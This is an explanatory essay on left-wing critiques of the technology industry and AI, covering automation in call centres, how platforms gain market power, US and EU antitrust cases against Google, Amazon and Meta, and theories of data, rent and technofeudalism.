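# Left-wing critiques of the technology industry and AI, and what they imply for work and the economy

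## What left critics mean by the technology industry's power

Left-wing criticism of the technology industry is about power. Critics examine how a few companies came to set the terms on which other people trade, work and communicate, and who ends up with the money. The companies are mostly American: Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and more recently AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the criticism predates modern AI, and critics have applied a good deal of it to AI with little change.

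"The left" here covers everyone from progressive liberals to revolutionary socialists. They disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. Four groups do most of the writing and campaigning.

Antimonopoly liberals want markets to work and think that a few dominant firms have stopped them from working. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) lists remedies typical of the group: enforce antitrust law strongly, tax and redistribute profits, and make companies pay for the energy they use and the damage they do. The Nation (2025) described US Democrats as divided on AI between economic populists who want to tame the industry and leaders who side with it. Only the populists count as left in the sense used here.

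Social democrats and trade unions accept private companies but want workers to share in the gains from technology through bargaining, taxes and shorter hours. In Speed Matters' *CWA announces union principles for artificial intelligence in the workplace*, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US union with many call-centre members, said its aim was to spread the benefits of new technologies, "not to stop" them. Parties have been less consistent. Kayser-Bril notes in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* that Germany's Social Democrats wrote in 2024 that digital productivity gains should shorten working time, but dropped the line a year later.

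Marxists see private ownership itself as the problem. They argue that owners choose machines partly to control workers, as Harry Braverman argued about factories and offices in 1974. Marxists can hold this view and still favour automation. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who draw on the Marxist tradition, demanded "full automation" and a universal basic income in their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*. Williams told Kayser-Bril that their programme would require public control of AI, presumably through the state or a supranational body.

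Digital rights and AI ethics researchers start from the people affected by automated decisions, such as a job applicant whom software marks down or residents of a neighbourhood where it sends more police. Schneier and Sanders called these researchers "reformers" in their 2023 essay *AI Risks*, and named Safiya Noble, Cathy O'Neil and Joy Buolamwini among them. Some would not call themselves left-wing, but they campaign alongside people who do. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy describes how her organisation, TechEquity, leads a California coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights, consumer and privacy groups.

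### Platforms, language models and the labour share

A platform is a digital service that connects groups of users, such as riders and drivers, and sets the terms on which they deal. Uber decides what the rider pays, what the driver gets and who receives the job. Its position rests on network effects. More drivers mean shorter waits for riders, and more riders make driving more worthwhile, so a rival with better terms but few users struggles to attract either side. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, describes another source of advantage. He puts the critics' case that Uber's main innovation was to get around each city's taxi code by calling itself a technology company.

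A large language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers take a huge body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training repeatedly compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make that token more likely. The result is a program that continues text fluently. Developers then train it further, rewarding answers that people prefer and, in newer "reasoning" models, step-by-step work on a problem. They can also connect it to a browser, a database or a phone line so that it can carry out tasks, in which case they usually call it an agent. Even then, the model writes one token at a time. People on the left disagree fiercely about how much this tells us about what it can do.

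The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. If an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, its labour share is 60%. If automation then raises output to 120 and pay to 66, workers earn 10% more but their share falls to 55%. The share can therefore fall while pay rises, though writers on all sides sometimes confuse the two. The figure also counts a chief executive's salary together with a call-centre agent's, so it can hide a widening gap between them.

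### From "The Californian Ideology" to the backlash of the 2010s

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) is the best-known early statement of the critique. It argues that the San Francisco counterculture and Silicon Valley business came to share a creed through technological determinism, the belief that new technology pushes society in a fixed direction whatever people decide. The heirs of the 1960s New Left expected computer networks to produce an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without censorship, while free-market conservatives expected an "electronic marketplace" in which the state would wither. People who held the Californian ideology didn't have to choose between these futures because they expected technology to bring both.

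Barbrook and Cameron answered by pointing to the industry's history. IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the US Defense Department. The internet depended almost entirely on federal money for about twenty years, and hobbyists and professionals wrote many of its key programs in their spare time. This history makes it hard for the owners of today's companies to treat public direction as foreign to the industry, though it doesn't show what those companies owe the public.

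The pair also thought the creed suited a "virtual class" of engineers, designers and programmers, who were well paid and free to set their own pace but worked on contracts that could end at any time. In an interview, *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), Barbrook said more bluntly that the ideology exists to mobilise these people "behind big capital and corporations".

The essay is weak evidence about California. Barbrook told Schneider that he and Cameron were too busy setting up a master's course to do research in the Bay Area, and relied on books, magazines and the internet. Louis Rossetto of *Wired*, the magazine they attacked, complained of "a profound ignorance of economics". They also assumed that managers could neither put the virtual class on an assembly line nor replace it with machines, which looks less plausible now. Thirty-one years later Merchant, himself a critic of the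 industry, told Bateman that there was little controversy over whether AI could write code.

In 1995 critics were targeting a set of beliefs. By the 2010s a few companies that had grown up with those beliefs were among the largest in the world, and critics turned to what the companies did. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures showed how much the US National Security Agency could learn from data held by companies. Ride-hailing and delivery firms built workforces of people they did not employ. *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (Uluorta and Quill, 2022) traces the beliefs through platforms and gig work to the "tech-lash", the press's name for the public turn against the big firms. Antimonopoly lawyers asked how the firms had got so large, while ethics researchers documented bias in the firms' software. The dispute extended to language models in 2020, when Timnit Gebru lost her job co-leading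 Google's AI ethics team after a conflict over the "stochastic parrots" paper on the models' dangers.

### How far AI reaches, and who benefits

Left critics of Uber didn't doubt that its app could summon a car, but left critics of AI disagree about the product as well as the company selling it. They raise two separate doubts. Doubt about reach is the view that AI can do much less, or will change the economy much less, than its makers claim. Doubt about benefit is the view that AI may work well and still leave most people worse off under present ownership and law.

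In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in early 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans attacks left-wing doubt about AI's reach. His examples include the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and the magazine *n+1*, which predicted in autumn 2025 that the technology's improvement would stall. No stall followed. Kagan-Kans thinks this attitude leaves the left with nothing to propose, since a fake technology would need no regulation. Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that unions, artists and environmental groups were already moving public opinion, and pointed to the Hollywood strikes of 2023 and local campaigns against data centres. Bracy mostly sided with Kagan-Kans about the politics. She wrote that dismissal of AI is widespread on the left, and that whether it is correct hardly matters politically because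 the technology is already reshaping society.

The two doubts are logically independent. Schneier and Sanders imagine an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give her more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software might be the same in both cases. The outcome is just as uncertain when the software is weak. People can lose their jobs to a poor chatbot if a manager believes the sales pitch, or the chatbot can go unused and harm nobody.

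Many critics hold both doubts at once. Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, opens by suggesting that AI could transform society even if it performs rather poorly. Kagan-Kans finds this incoherent, because it means bosses would fill jobs with something that can't do them. But bosses act on what they expect AI to do, and a cheap, bad product can ruin the makers of a good one. Merchant's example is the wide frame of the early 1800s, which let less skilled workers make stockings by stitching pieces of cloth together. These stockings fell apart at the seam, but they still undercut the craftsmen who knitted stockings whole.

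The objection is still partly right, though. Bateman suggested to Merchant that if AI is mainly an excuse for layoffs and then flops, the episode should end fairly quickly. That seems right as far as it goes. A bad chatbot can wreck a department, but it seems unlikely to hold down wages across a whole economy for decades. A technology's reach limits how large some of its harms can get, and so how large a remedy they call for.

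### One chatbot, four critics

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot". The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. But staff said in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted an "error" to Information Age.

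A critic with both doubts would say that the bot never did the work and that the bank used it to disguise an ordinary cost cut at the staff's expense. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, came close to saying this when she accused the bank of "trying to dress up job cuts as innovation".

A critic who doubts the reach but not the benefit sees the bank as a gullible buyer. It believed its own forecast, but customers kept calling and it had to back down, like a firm that has bought equipment that doesn't work. This critic worries about hype and wasted investment, but doesn't object to software that does help staff.

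A critic might expect the bot to work but doubt that staff or callers will benefit. She would see the reversal as only a delay, expecting the bot to improve, the next cuts to last, and shareholders to keep the savings. She could cite *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026), which reported the new cuts after an earlier round of about 300 but tied only six positions directly to automation.

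Social democrats with neither doubt are rarer. They expect bots to take the routine calls and trust existing law and bargaining to spread the gain. They think the system worked in this case, since a union went to a tribunal and the bank backed down, but they object to how the bank treated its staff along the way.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from another call centre on how much of the work AI can do. It reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that took standardised enquiries, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The AI made eligible chats 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Only 5.8% of all chats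 were eligible, and the agent finished about a third of the chats it took without human help. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these figures probably understate what a call centre could automate now.

Both camps can quote the chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish payments company. He conceded that judging customer service too much by cost had led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025), and the company began hiring human agents again. He also told a reporter that Klarna's customer service bot still handled 1.3 million requests a month, work that had once taken about 800 people (OODA Loop).

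Headcounts suggest that customer service employment is shrinking but is still some way from disappearing. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Of these, 21% had cut staff because of AI, by 16.7% on average over 18 months, and 7% had rehired after earlier cuts. Averaged over all 275 organisations, ignoring differences in size, the reduction was about 3.5%. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global headcount in October 2026 at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, with eight straight quarters of year-on-year decline. The timing fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't prove that they caused the decline. Not every country has seen a fall. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, found that the Philippine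 industry was still growing, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that customer support would be "totally gone".

Whether workers benefit depends largely on what the employer uses the software for. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study in which an assistant that suggested replies raised support agents' productivity by 15%, and by up to 30% among the less experienced. But higher productivity does not necessarily raise pay, and workers' own accounts are gloomier. Most of the nearly 3,000 call-centre members who answered a 2023 CWA survey said that AI tools sped up their work, widened monitoring and raised stress without improving service, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing*. A union polling its own members is not a neutral source, but Salaam, who presented the survey to the US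 Senate for CWA, volunteered that not every type of AI tool caused these harms.

In the Alibaba experiment, the company paid its workers per chat, and for eligible chats it paid them whether the AI or the human finished the job. That was a management decision. Nothing in the software would have prevented Alibaba from halving the rate for chats that the AI finished.

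## How platforms turn market position into income

Alibaba could set the rate per chat because its workers depended on it for their income. Platforms can hold similar power over businesses that look independent, such as a shop that sells through Amazon or a newspaper that sells advertising space through Google. Critics describe a sequence in which a platform loses money to grow, becomes hard to leave, decides which sellers buyers see, and then raises its charges or lets the service get worse.

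### Growing at a loss

Uber spent years selling rides for less than they cost. In Next Big Idea Club's *Why Does Everything Online Suck Now?*, Cory Doctorow says Uber lost 41 cents on every dollar, or $31 billion over 13 years. He also says the losses continued until all of Uber's competitors had left the market, but Lyft survived in the United States. Still, the spending brought Uber large numbers of riders and drivers in the same cities at the same time, an advantage more durable than low fares.

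US antitrust authorities judge market power by consumer welfare, which they traditionally measure through prices and output, as Cheng (2017) explains in *The Economist Cover Story and Briefing Allude to Vol. 126 Note*. Cheap rides look harmless by that standard. Since 1993 the Supreme Court has also required anyone alleging predatory pricing to show that the defendant sold below cost and was likely to recover its losses. Judges tend to assume that few firms would try predatory pricing, because rivals can return as soon as prices rise.

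Lina Khan attacked this reasoning in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which she wrote as a law student at Yale. Amazon had grown enormously while making little profit, and she argued that investors rewarded it for putting growth first, so years of losses could be a rational plan. It was also building a marketplace, a delivery network and a cloud business that its competitors needed. Amazon could therefore recover its losses from sellers or on other products, and a test based on short-run consumer prices would miss both. Khan also objected that Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers and can use what it learns from their sales to undercut them.

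One of her examples was Quidsi, the company behind Diapers.com. Amazon cut its own nappy prices steeply, Quidsi struggled to keep up, and Amazon bought it in 2010. A free-market rebuttal, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, argues that Amazon's pricing was not predatory and that consumers benefited. Parents did get cheap nappies for a while. Quidsi's co-founder later started another online retailer, Jet.com, which Walmart bought for about $3 billion, so a well-funded founder could still enter the market.

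Khan's remark about Amazon's meagre profits is now out of date, since the company earned about $59 billion in 2024. She would have predicted roughly this, but the profits only partly support her theory about retail, because more than half of that year's operating profit came from cloud computing.

### Why users and sellers stay

Network effects can keep people on a service that all of them would like to leave. Suppose a woman values each friend she can reach on a messaging app at $1 a month, and all 50 of her friends use the same one. A rival app is worth an extra $10 a month to her because it is better made, but only five of her friends have joined. She gets $50 a month from the old app and would get $15 from the new one, so she stays. Her friends stay for the same reason, even though each of them would get $60 if they all moved together.

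The effect is weaker when people can use several services at once. Many drivers run Uber and Lyft on the same phone and take whichever job comes first. Extra drivers also matter less once the wait is down to a few minutes. A platform that wants to keep its position therefore has reason to make it harder to leave, or even to use a rival on the side.

Some obstacles to switching are unplanned. A seller on Amazon, for example, builds up reviews and a sales history that don't transfer to another site. Companies create other obstacles deliberately. On a podcast from the digital rights group EFF, Doctorow describes how HP printers check whether a cartridge came from HP, which helps the company charge, by his estimate, $10,000 a gallon for ink.

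Amazon allegedly uses the Buy Box, the panel on a product page where most shoppers click to buy, to discourage sellers from charging less on other sites. Several sellers may offer the same item, and Amazon picks whose offer goes in the panel. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, contends that until 2019 Amazon's contracts expressly banned sellers from discounting elsewhere. The FTC also contends that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price on another site. Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust.

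### A $100 sale

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Amazon's fee schedule. A seller charges $100 for a lamp, whether on a marketplace or on its own website. The referral fee is the marketplace's commission on the sale.

| | Marketplace, before fees rise | Marketplace, after fees rise | Own website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Referral or card-payment fee | $15 | $15 | $3 |
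| Delivery | $20 | $20 | $22 |
| Advertising | $10 | $15 | $15 |
| Lamp and overheads | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Profit per sale | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| Sales per month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Monthly profit | $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

A $5 rise in advertising costs halves the seller's profit. Each lamp sold through the seller's own website is now three times as profitable, but leaving the marketplace would still lose the seller $2,000 a month because most of its buyers would stay there. It expects 200 sales a month on its own site and would need 334 to do better. The marketplace could add another $2 to its fees before leaving became worthwhile. The seller's potential earnings elsewhere limit the fee far more than the marketplace's own costs do.

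The seller might try using both, offering the lamp for $95 on its own site, where it would make $10 on each sale and the buyer would save $5. But if the marketplace notices and removes the lamp from the Buy Box, the seller could lose most of its 1,000 sales there. It might prefer to pass on the fee by charging about $106 everywhere. The increase is slightly more than $5 because the marketplace also takes 15% of it. People who never use the marketplace would then pay for its fees. According to Rhodes, this is the substance of the FTC's claim that Amazon's rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year.

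Advertising prices can rise without any announcement because sellers bid against each other for places in the search results. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, alleging that it had secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Amazon (2026) replied that the average cost per click on its sponsored product ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024. It also said the share of clicks leading to a purchase grew 24% from 2021 to 2025.

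Both of Amazon's figures can be true while sellers pay more. Suppose a click costs $1 and an ad needs ten clicks to produce a sale. If ads bring in half of a seller's sales, the seller spends an average of $5 on advertising per sale, counting all sales. If paid results then push unpaid ones down the page, ads might bring in 80% of sales. Even if each ad sale now takes eight clicks instead of ten, the average rises to $6.40. Total advertising spending per dollar of sales would be a more useful measure, but Amazon's two figures don't include it.

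### Doctorow's account of decay

Doctorow (2024) calls this pattern "enshittification", a word he coined and the American Dialect Society chose as its word of the year for 2023. In *An Audacious Plan to Halt the Internet's Enshittification*, he says platforms are good to their users at first, then abuse users to please business customers, then abuse the business customers and keep the value for themselves, and then die. On Amazon, this would mean cheap goods and fast delivery, then search results full of advertisements, then higher charges for the sellers who buy those advertisements.

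In The Wire's interview *How to save the internet from enshittification*, Doctorow attributes the change to the weakening of four restraints on companies: competition, regulation, interoperability and worker power. Greed alone can't explain the change, since the companies were presumably also seeking profit in 2005.

Competition mattered because badly treated customers could go elsewhere. In *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (2024), Doctorow blames two generations of lax antitrust enforcement for letting companies buy their rivals. He thinks regulation failed as a result, because five firms can agree on what to ask for and capture a regulator more easily than a hundred quarrelling firms can.

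Interoperability means that one company's product works with another's, with or without permission. Rival ink makers worked out how to pass the printer's cartridge check, so HP had to worry about driving customers to them. Section 1201 of the 1998 US Digital Millennium Copyright Act often makes it illegal to break such digital locks. Worker power meant that engineers could refuse to make a product worse while employers were competing to hire them. Large layoffs since 2022 have made refusal riskier for these workers, whom Barbrook and Cameron called the virtual class.

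The theory is better at explaining why a platform can get worse than at predicting what happens next. Google, Amazon and Meta are far from dying. Technology companies were also less restrained in the past than the account suggests, since Microsoft dominated personal computing throughout the 1990s. Doctorow's claim in the *Locus* essay that regulation is "a dead letter" without competition fits awkwardly with the lawsuits that US enforcers have brought since 2020 against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, under presidents of both parties. The results of those lawsuits so far fit his claim better.

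### What the platforms' defenders reply

An obvious reply is that people like these services and many of them are free. When Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers surveyed Americans for a 2019 paper, the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. This is strong evidence that search is valuable, but much weaker evidence that Google's dominance of it is, because people would presumably keep most of the benefit if several search engines competed.

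Size can also lower costs. In the lamp example, the marketplace delivers for $2 less than the seller could alone, and a real gap could be much wider. The seller also starts with $10,000 a month from the marketplace, compared with $3,000 from its own site. The marketplace created that difference by bringing buyers together, and it can reasonably charge for that. A high fee alone is therefore poor evidence of abuse. Better evidence would be a fee that kept rising while the service did not improve, or a rule that penalized sellers for charging less elsewhere.

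Defenders also point to new entrants. TikTok drew a lot of attention away from Facebook and Instagram within a few years, and people now ask chatbots questions they once typed into Google. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, reports that judges in Google's search case and later its advertising case treated possible disruption by AI as a reason against a break-up. She thinks events have since shown the opposite in search. A new technology doesn't guarantee a new leader, since Google can put its own chatbot, Gemini, in front of everyone who already uses its search engine.

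### What the courts have decided

The US government has twice proved that Google holds illegal monopolies, but it has not yet broken up any part of the company. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search. Google handled about 90% of American queries and had paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Department of Justice, which brought the case, described a cycle in which Google used its monopoly profits to buy the placements that shut rivals out.

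In September 2025, Mehta banned Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with rivals and to supply them with search results and ads while they build their own. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying for placement. Both sides have appealed. The states suing alongside the Justice Department want a ban on payments for default status, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. They argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google argues that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The department and Google have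 asked the appeal court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The second case concerns advertisements on other companies' websites. Publishers used Google's ad server, DFP, to fill the spaces on their pages. Google's exchange, AdX, auctioned each space, and its buying tool, AdWords, brought in advertisers. Google worked for both the seller and the buyer and ran the auction between them. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken the law by monopolising parts of this business and tying AdX to DFP. Montoya lists policies that favoured Google, among them "Last Look", which gave AdX the amount of the best rival bid before it made its own.

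The Department of Justice wanted Google to sell AdX and, if necessary, much of DFP. It argued that rules about conduct alone would require Google to act "contrary to its economic incentives" and make the court a permanent supervisor. Google countered that the government's own lead economist had testified that well-crafted and enforced rules would make a sale unnecessary. In September 2026 Brinkema sided with Google on the sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya, who is critical of the ruling, says the judge thought a break-up too complex and faulted the government for having no committed buyer. The rules she imposed will last six years, rather than the fifteen the government had requested.

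The FTC argued that Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", but Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case after a trial in 2025. He ruled that Meta is not a monopoly today, given competition from services such as TikTok and YouTube. The FTC is trying to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta told the appeal court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's. Meta says this proves that it now competes with video services. Doctorow's readers might take the same figures as proof of decay, since people joined Facebook to see their friends, and both interpretations could be right.

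No court has yet ruled on the main claims against Amazon. Judge John Chun has set the FTC's pricing case for trial in Seattle on 29 March 2027, although Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* described a dispute over whether the trial can start then. In a separate California case, a judge refused to block Amazon's alleged price-fixing before trial. Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid* reported that the judge criticised the state for a "last-minute request" about conduct it had not shown to be continuing.

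Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has failed in all three of its attempts so far to break up large technology firms, with the Amazon and Apple trials still to come. Investors seem unworried. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) noted that shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, had risen 45% since the search remedies. Enthusiasm for AI explains some of that rise, but a serious threat to the company's income would probably have held the share price down.

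The European Union has formally gone further. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own ad exchange, according to Digiday's *Google, the ‘Teflon monopolist,’ braces for even more challenges*. The Commission believes that only selling part of the business would fix the problem, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. The case rests on ordinary competition law, which requires officials to prove abuse after it has happened.

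Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has imposed standing duties on "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission designates. They may not rank their own products above similar ones from rivals or stop sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. Large messaging services must let users exchange messages with people on smaller services that request it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The first fines, in April 2025, were far below that limit, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

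### What each remedy would change

A break-up changes the owner's incentives. An independent AdX would have no reason to favour DFP, so nobody would need to monitor it for favouritism. But splitting a company leaves network effects intact. If Amazon had to sell its delivery arm, competition between carriers might lower the lamp seller's $20 delivery charge, but the buyers would still be on the marketplace and the seller would still expect 200 sales on its own site.

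Interoperability makes leaving easier. Brinkema's ruling requires AdX to submit real-time bids to rival ad servers (Department of Justice, 2026), so a publisher can drop DFP without losing Google's advertisers. Google must also connect both products to Prebid, an open-source auction system. The effect of interoperability on a shop is less clear, but a seller might, for example, be able to take its reviews and ratings with it. If that raised the lamp seller's expected sales on its own site from 200 to 334, it could credibly threaten to leave, and the threat might hold down the marketplace's fee even if the seller stayed.

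Non-discrimination rules limit how a platform can use its control over ranking and access. According to Montoya's summary, Google may no longer steer AdWords bids towards its own exchange, except where advertisers' instructions on returns call for it. A similar rule would stop Amazon from removing the lamp seller from the Buy Box for charging $95 elsewhere, so the seller could use a lower price to draw customers away from the marketplace. Khan's alternative to stronger antitrust law was a broad non-discrimination rule that would give a dominant platform the duties of a common carrier, such as a railway that must serve every customer on fair terms.

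Conduct rules require someone to check that the company follows them. The Justice Department warned Brinkema that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", and a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will now have to try to detect them. Brinkema also rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation, according to Montoya, which may discourage the publishers best placed to notice cheating from complaining. A break-up avoids much of this supervision, but separating the businesses is difficult and might sacrifice some economies of scale. For marketplaces, a ban on penalising sellers who charge less elsewhere looks like the best place to start, because an outsider can test compliance by cutting a price on another site and seeing what happens to the marketplace listing.

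Antimonopoly liberals would count lower fees as a success in themselves, but socialists have reason to be less satisfied, because competition law leaves the seller to decide what to do with the savings. If the lamp seller gets its $5 back, it can cut the price, raise its packers' wages or keep the money.

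## Data, rent and the dispute over whether capitalism has changed

Antimonopoly liberals and socialists can agree that the lamp seller pays too much and still disagree about what it is paying for. The fee may be the price of a service, like a haulier's charge, or a toll the seller pays because the marketplace stands between it and its buyers. Left-wing theorists differ over how much of the industry's income comes from such tolls, and some think it is now so much that the companies are no longer capitalist in the usual sense.

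### Profit and rent

In this dispute, profit is what a firm earns by investing capital to produce something and selling it in competition with others. An unusually high profit attracts rivals, who copy the method and cut prices until the firm earns roughly what it could earn elsewhere. Rent is income above what competition would allow, earned by controlling something that others must use. Rent lasts because rivals can't reproduce or bypass the thing being controlled.

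The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, discusses the economist Duncan Foley's example of a waterfall whose owner "need not lift a finger" to be paid. Suppose a steam-powered mill makes a bolt of cloth for $100 and a mill on the waterfall makes it for $90. The waterfall's owner can charge the miller up to $10 a bolt, because nobody can build another waterfall. If the miller had saved the $10 with a better loom, other mills would have bought the same loom and the saving would have gone into lower prices.

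In the lamp example, the marketplace takes $50 of each $100 sale once its fees have risen. If its costs are $27 and an ordinary return on its capital is $3, $20 remains. That $20 is rent if rivals can't match the marketplace, but a temporary reward for good engineering if they soon will. The company's accounts would combine it with the $3 return and show $23 of profit, which is one reason published figures rarely settle the argument.

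A firm can earn profit without employing anyone, so a highly automated technology company isn't collecting rent just because it needs few workers. Morozov gives the example of an automated car wash and cites Marx's view that a capitalist with no workers would still earn profit.

### Data as raw material and as a means of prediction

In *Platform Capitalism*, Srnicek (2016) treats data as a raw material, like oil. Users' activity takes place on the platform, so its owner can record it. The company uses the records to improve its search results or target its advertisements better, which attracts more users and produces more records. Network effects push each company towards monopoly in its own field, but the search for data also takes it into the others' fields, where it has to compete. To keep up, it must build data centres and buy firms that collect or analyse data. Srnicek concludes from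 these pressures that the companies "remain capitalist".

Srnicek rejects the popular idea that users are unpaid workers. Competition pushes a factory owner to get more out of each hour of work, but nobody presses Facebook users to message their friends more efficiently. Advertisers buy Google's promise to match them with likely customers and don't receive personal data. Srnicek concludes that if users aren't workers, advertising platforms live off value that other industries produce. He therefore considers some of these firms parasitic, although he is the theorist who insists most firmly that they are capitalist.

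His predictions have a mixed record. In *The challenges of platform capitalism*, a summary of the book for the British think tank IPPR, he expected Google, Facebook and Amazon to clash more as they expanded, and they have done so in AI. He also expected most firms like Uber and Airbnb to go bankrupt, serve only the rich or change their business, but Uber reported its first annual operating profit for 2023. He seems to have underrated how much a firm could earn by controlling how riders and drivers are matched, even if it owned few cars.

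Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, is more interested in what companies can do to people with the data. According to Zuboff (2020), companies claim people's experience as data and use part of it to improve their services. They feed the rest, which she calls "behavioral surplus", into software that predicts what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses. To improve the predictions, companies need more data, then more varied data, and finally they need to steer people's behaviour, because that makes it easiest to predict. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019) calls this a "rogue mutation of capitalism", so she doesn't think capitalism has ended.

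The evidence that technology companies can steer people's behaviour is weaker than the evidence that they collect data about them. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million American Facebook users, which Robert Bond and colleagues published in 2012, messages about voting produced an estimated 340,000 extra votes. That could swing a close election, but it is about one vote for every 180 users, so Facebook had little influence over any particular person.

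Morozov thinks Zuboff also misses the main source of Google's profit. He compares Google with Spotify, which tracks its users and sells advertising too. Spotify spent about $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018, and lost $810 million in 2020. Alphabet made $41 billion that year, and Google mostly didn't pay for the web pages it indexed. Spotify has since become profitable while still paying for music, which weakens the contrast. But Morozov is still right that free access to other people's pages is worth a great deal to Google, regardless of what it knows about the person searching.

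### Tolls on trade and on knowledge

Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, thinks capitalism is already dead. *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (Varoufakis, 2025) describes someone shopping for an espresso machine on Amazon. The algorithm has learned from her past searches and purchases what she wants and how much she will pay, and it chooses which sellers she sees. Amazon keeps up to 40% of the price, which manufacturers accept because they would otherwise vanish from the results. Varoufakis calls the algorithms, data centres and cables "cloud capital" and Amazon's cut "cloud rent". He likens the arrangement to Gosplan, the Soviet planning committee, because an authority matches buyer with seller before the price is set. In his view, this has replaced markets with "technofeudalism".

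But sellers on Amazon set their own prices and compete for the same shoppers, who can look at another website in a few seconds. Varoufakis writes that cloud capital "produces nothing" except power over people, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's cloud business, whose customers rent computing they would otherwise have to build themselves.

The French economist Cédric Durand argues more carefully, in *Technoféodalisme* (2020) and his replies to critics, that the companies control how other firms coordinate. A supplier whose stock levels feed into Walmart's system, for example, gets its orders from that system. In *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (2022), Durand says the income from such a position is closer to "a road toll" than to payment in a market. The toll leaves other firms with less profit and less reason to invest, so the wider economy stagnates.

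Durand doesn't think we are returning to the Middle Ages. He uses the historian Guy Bois's definition of feudalism, which combines small-scale individual production with a levy that lords took by political force. Production today is large-scale and collective, but Durand sees something like the levy coming back. He says the system will have changed when this kind of appropriation exceeds the ordinary exploitation of workers. He concedes that whether this has happened "remains empirically uncertain" and that adequate statistics don't yet exist, so his threshold can't be applied yet.

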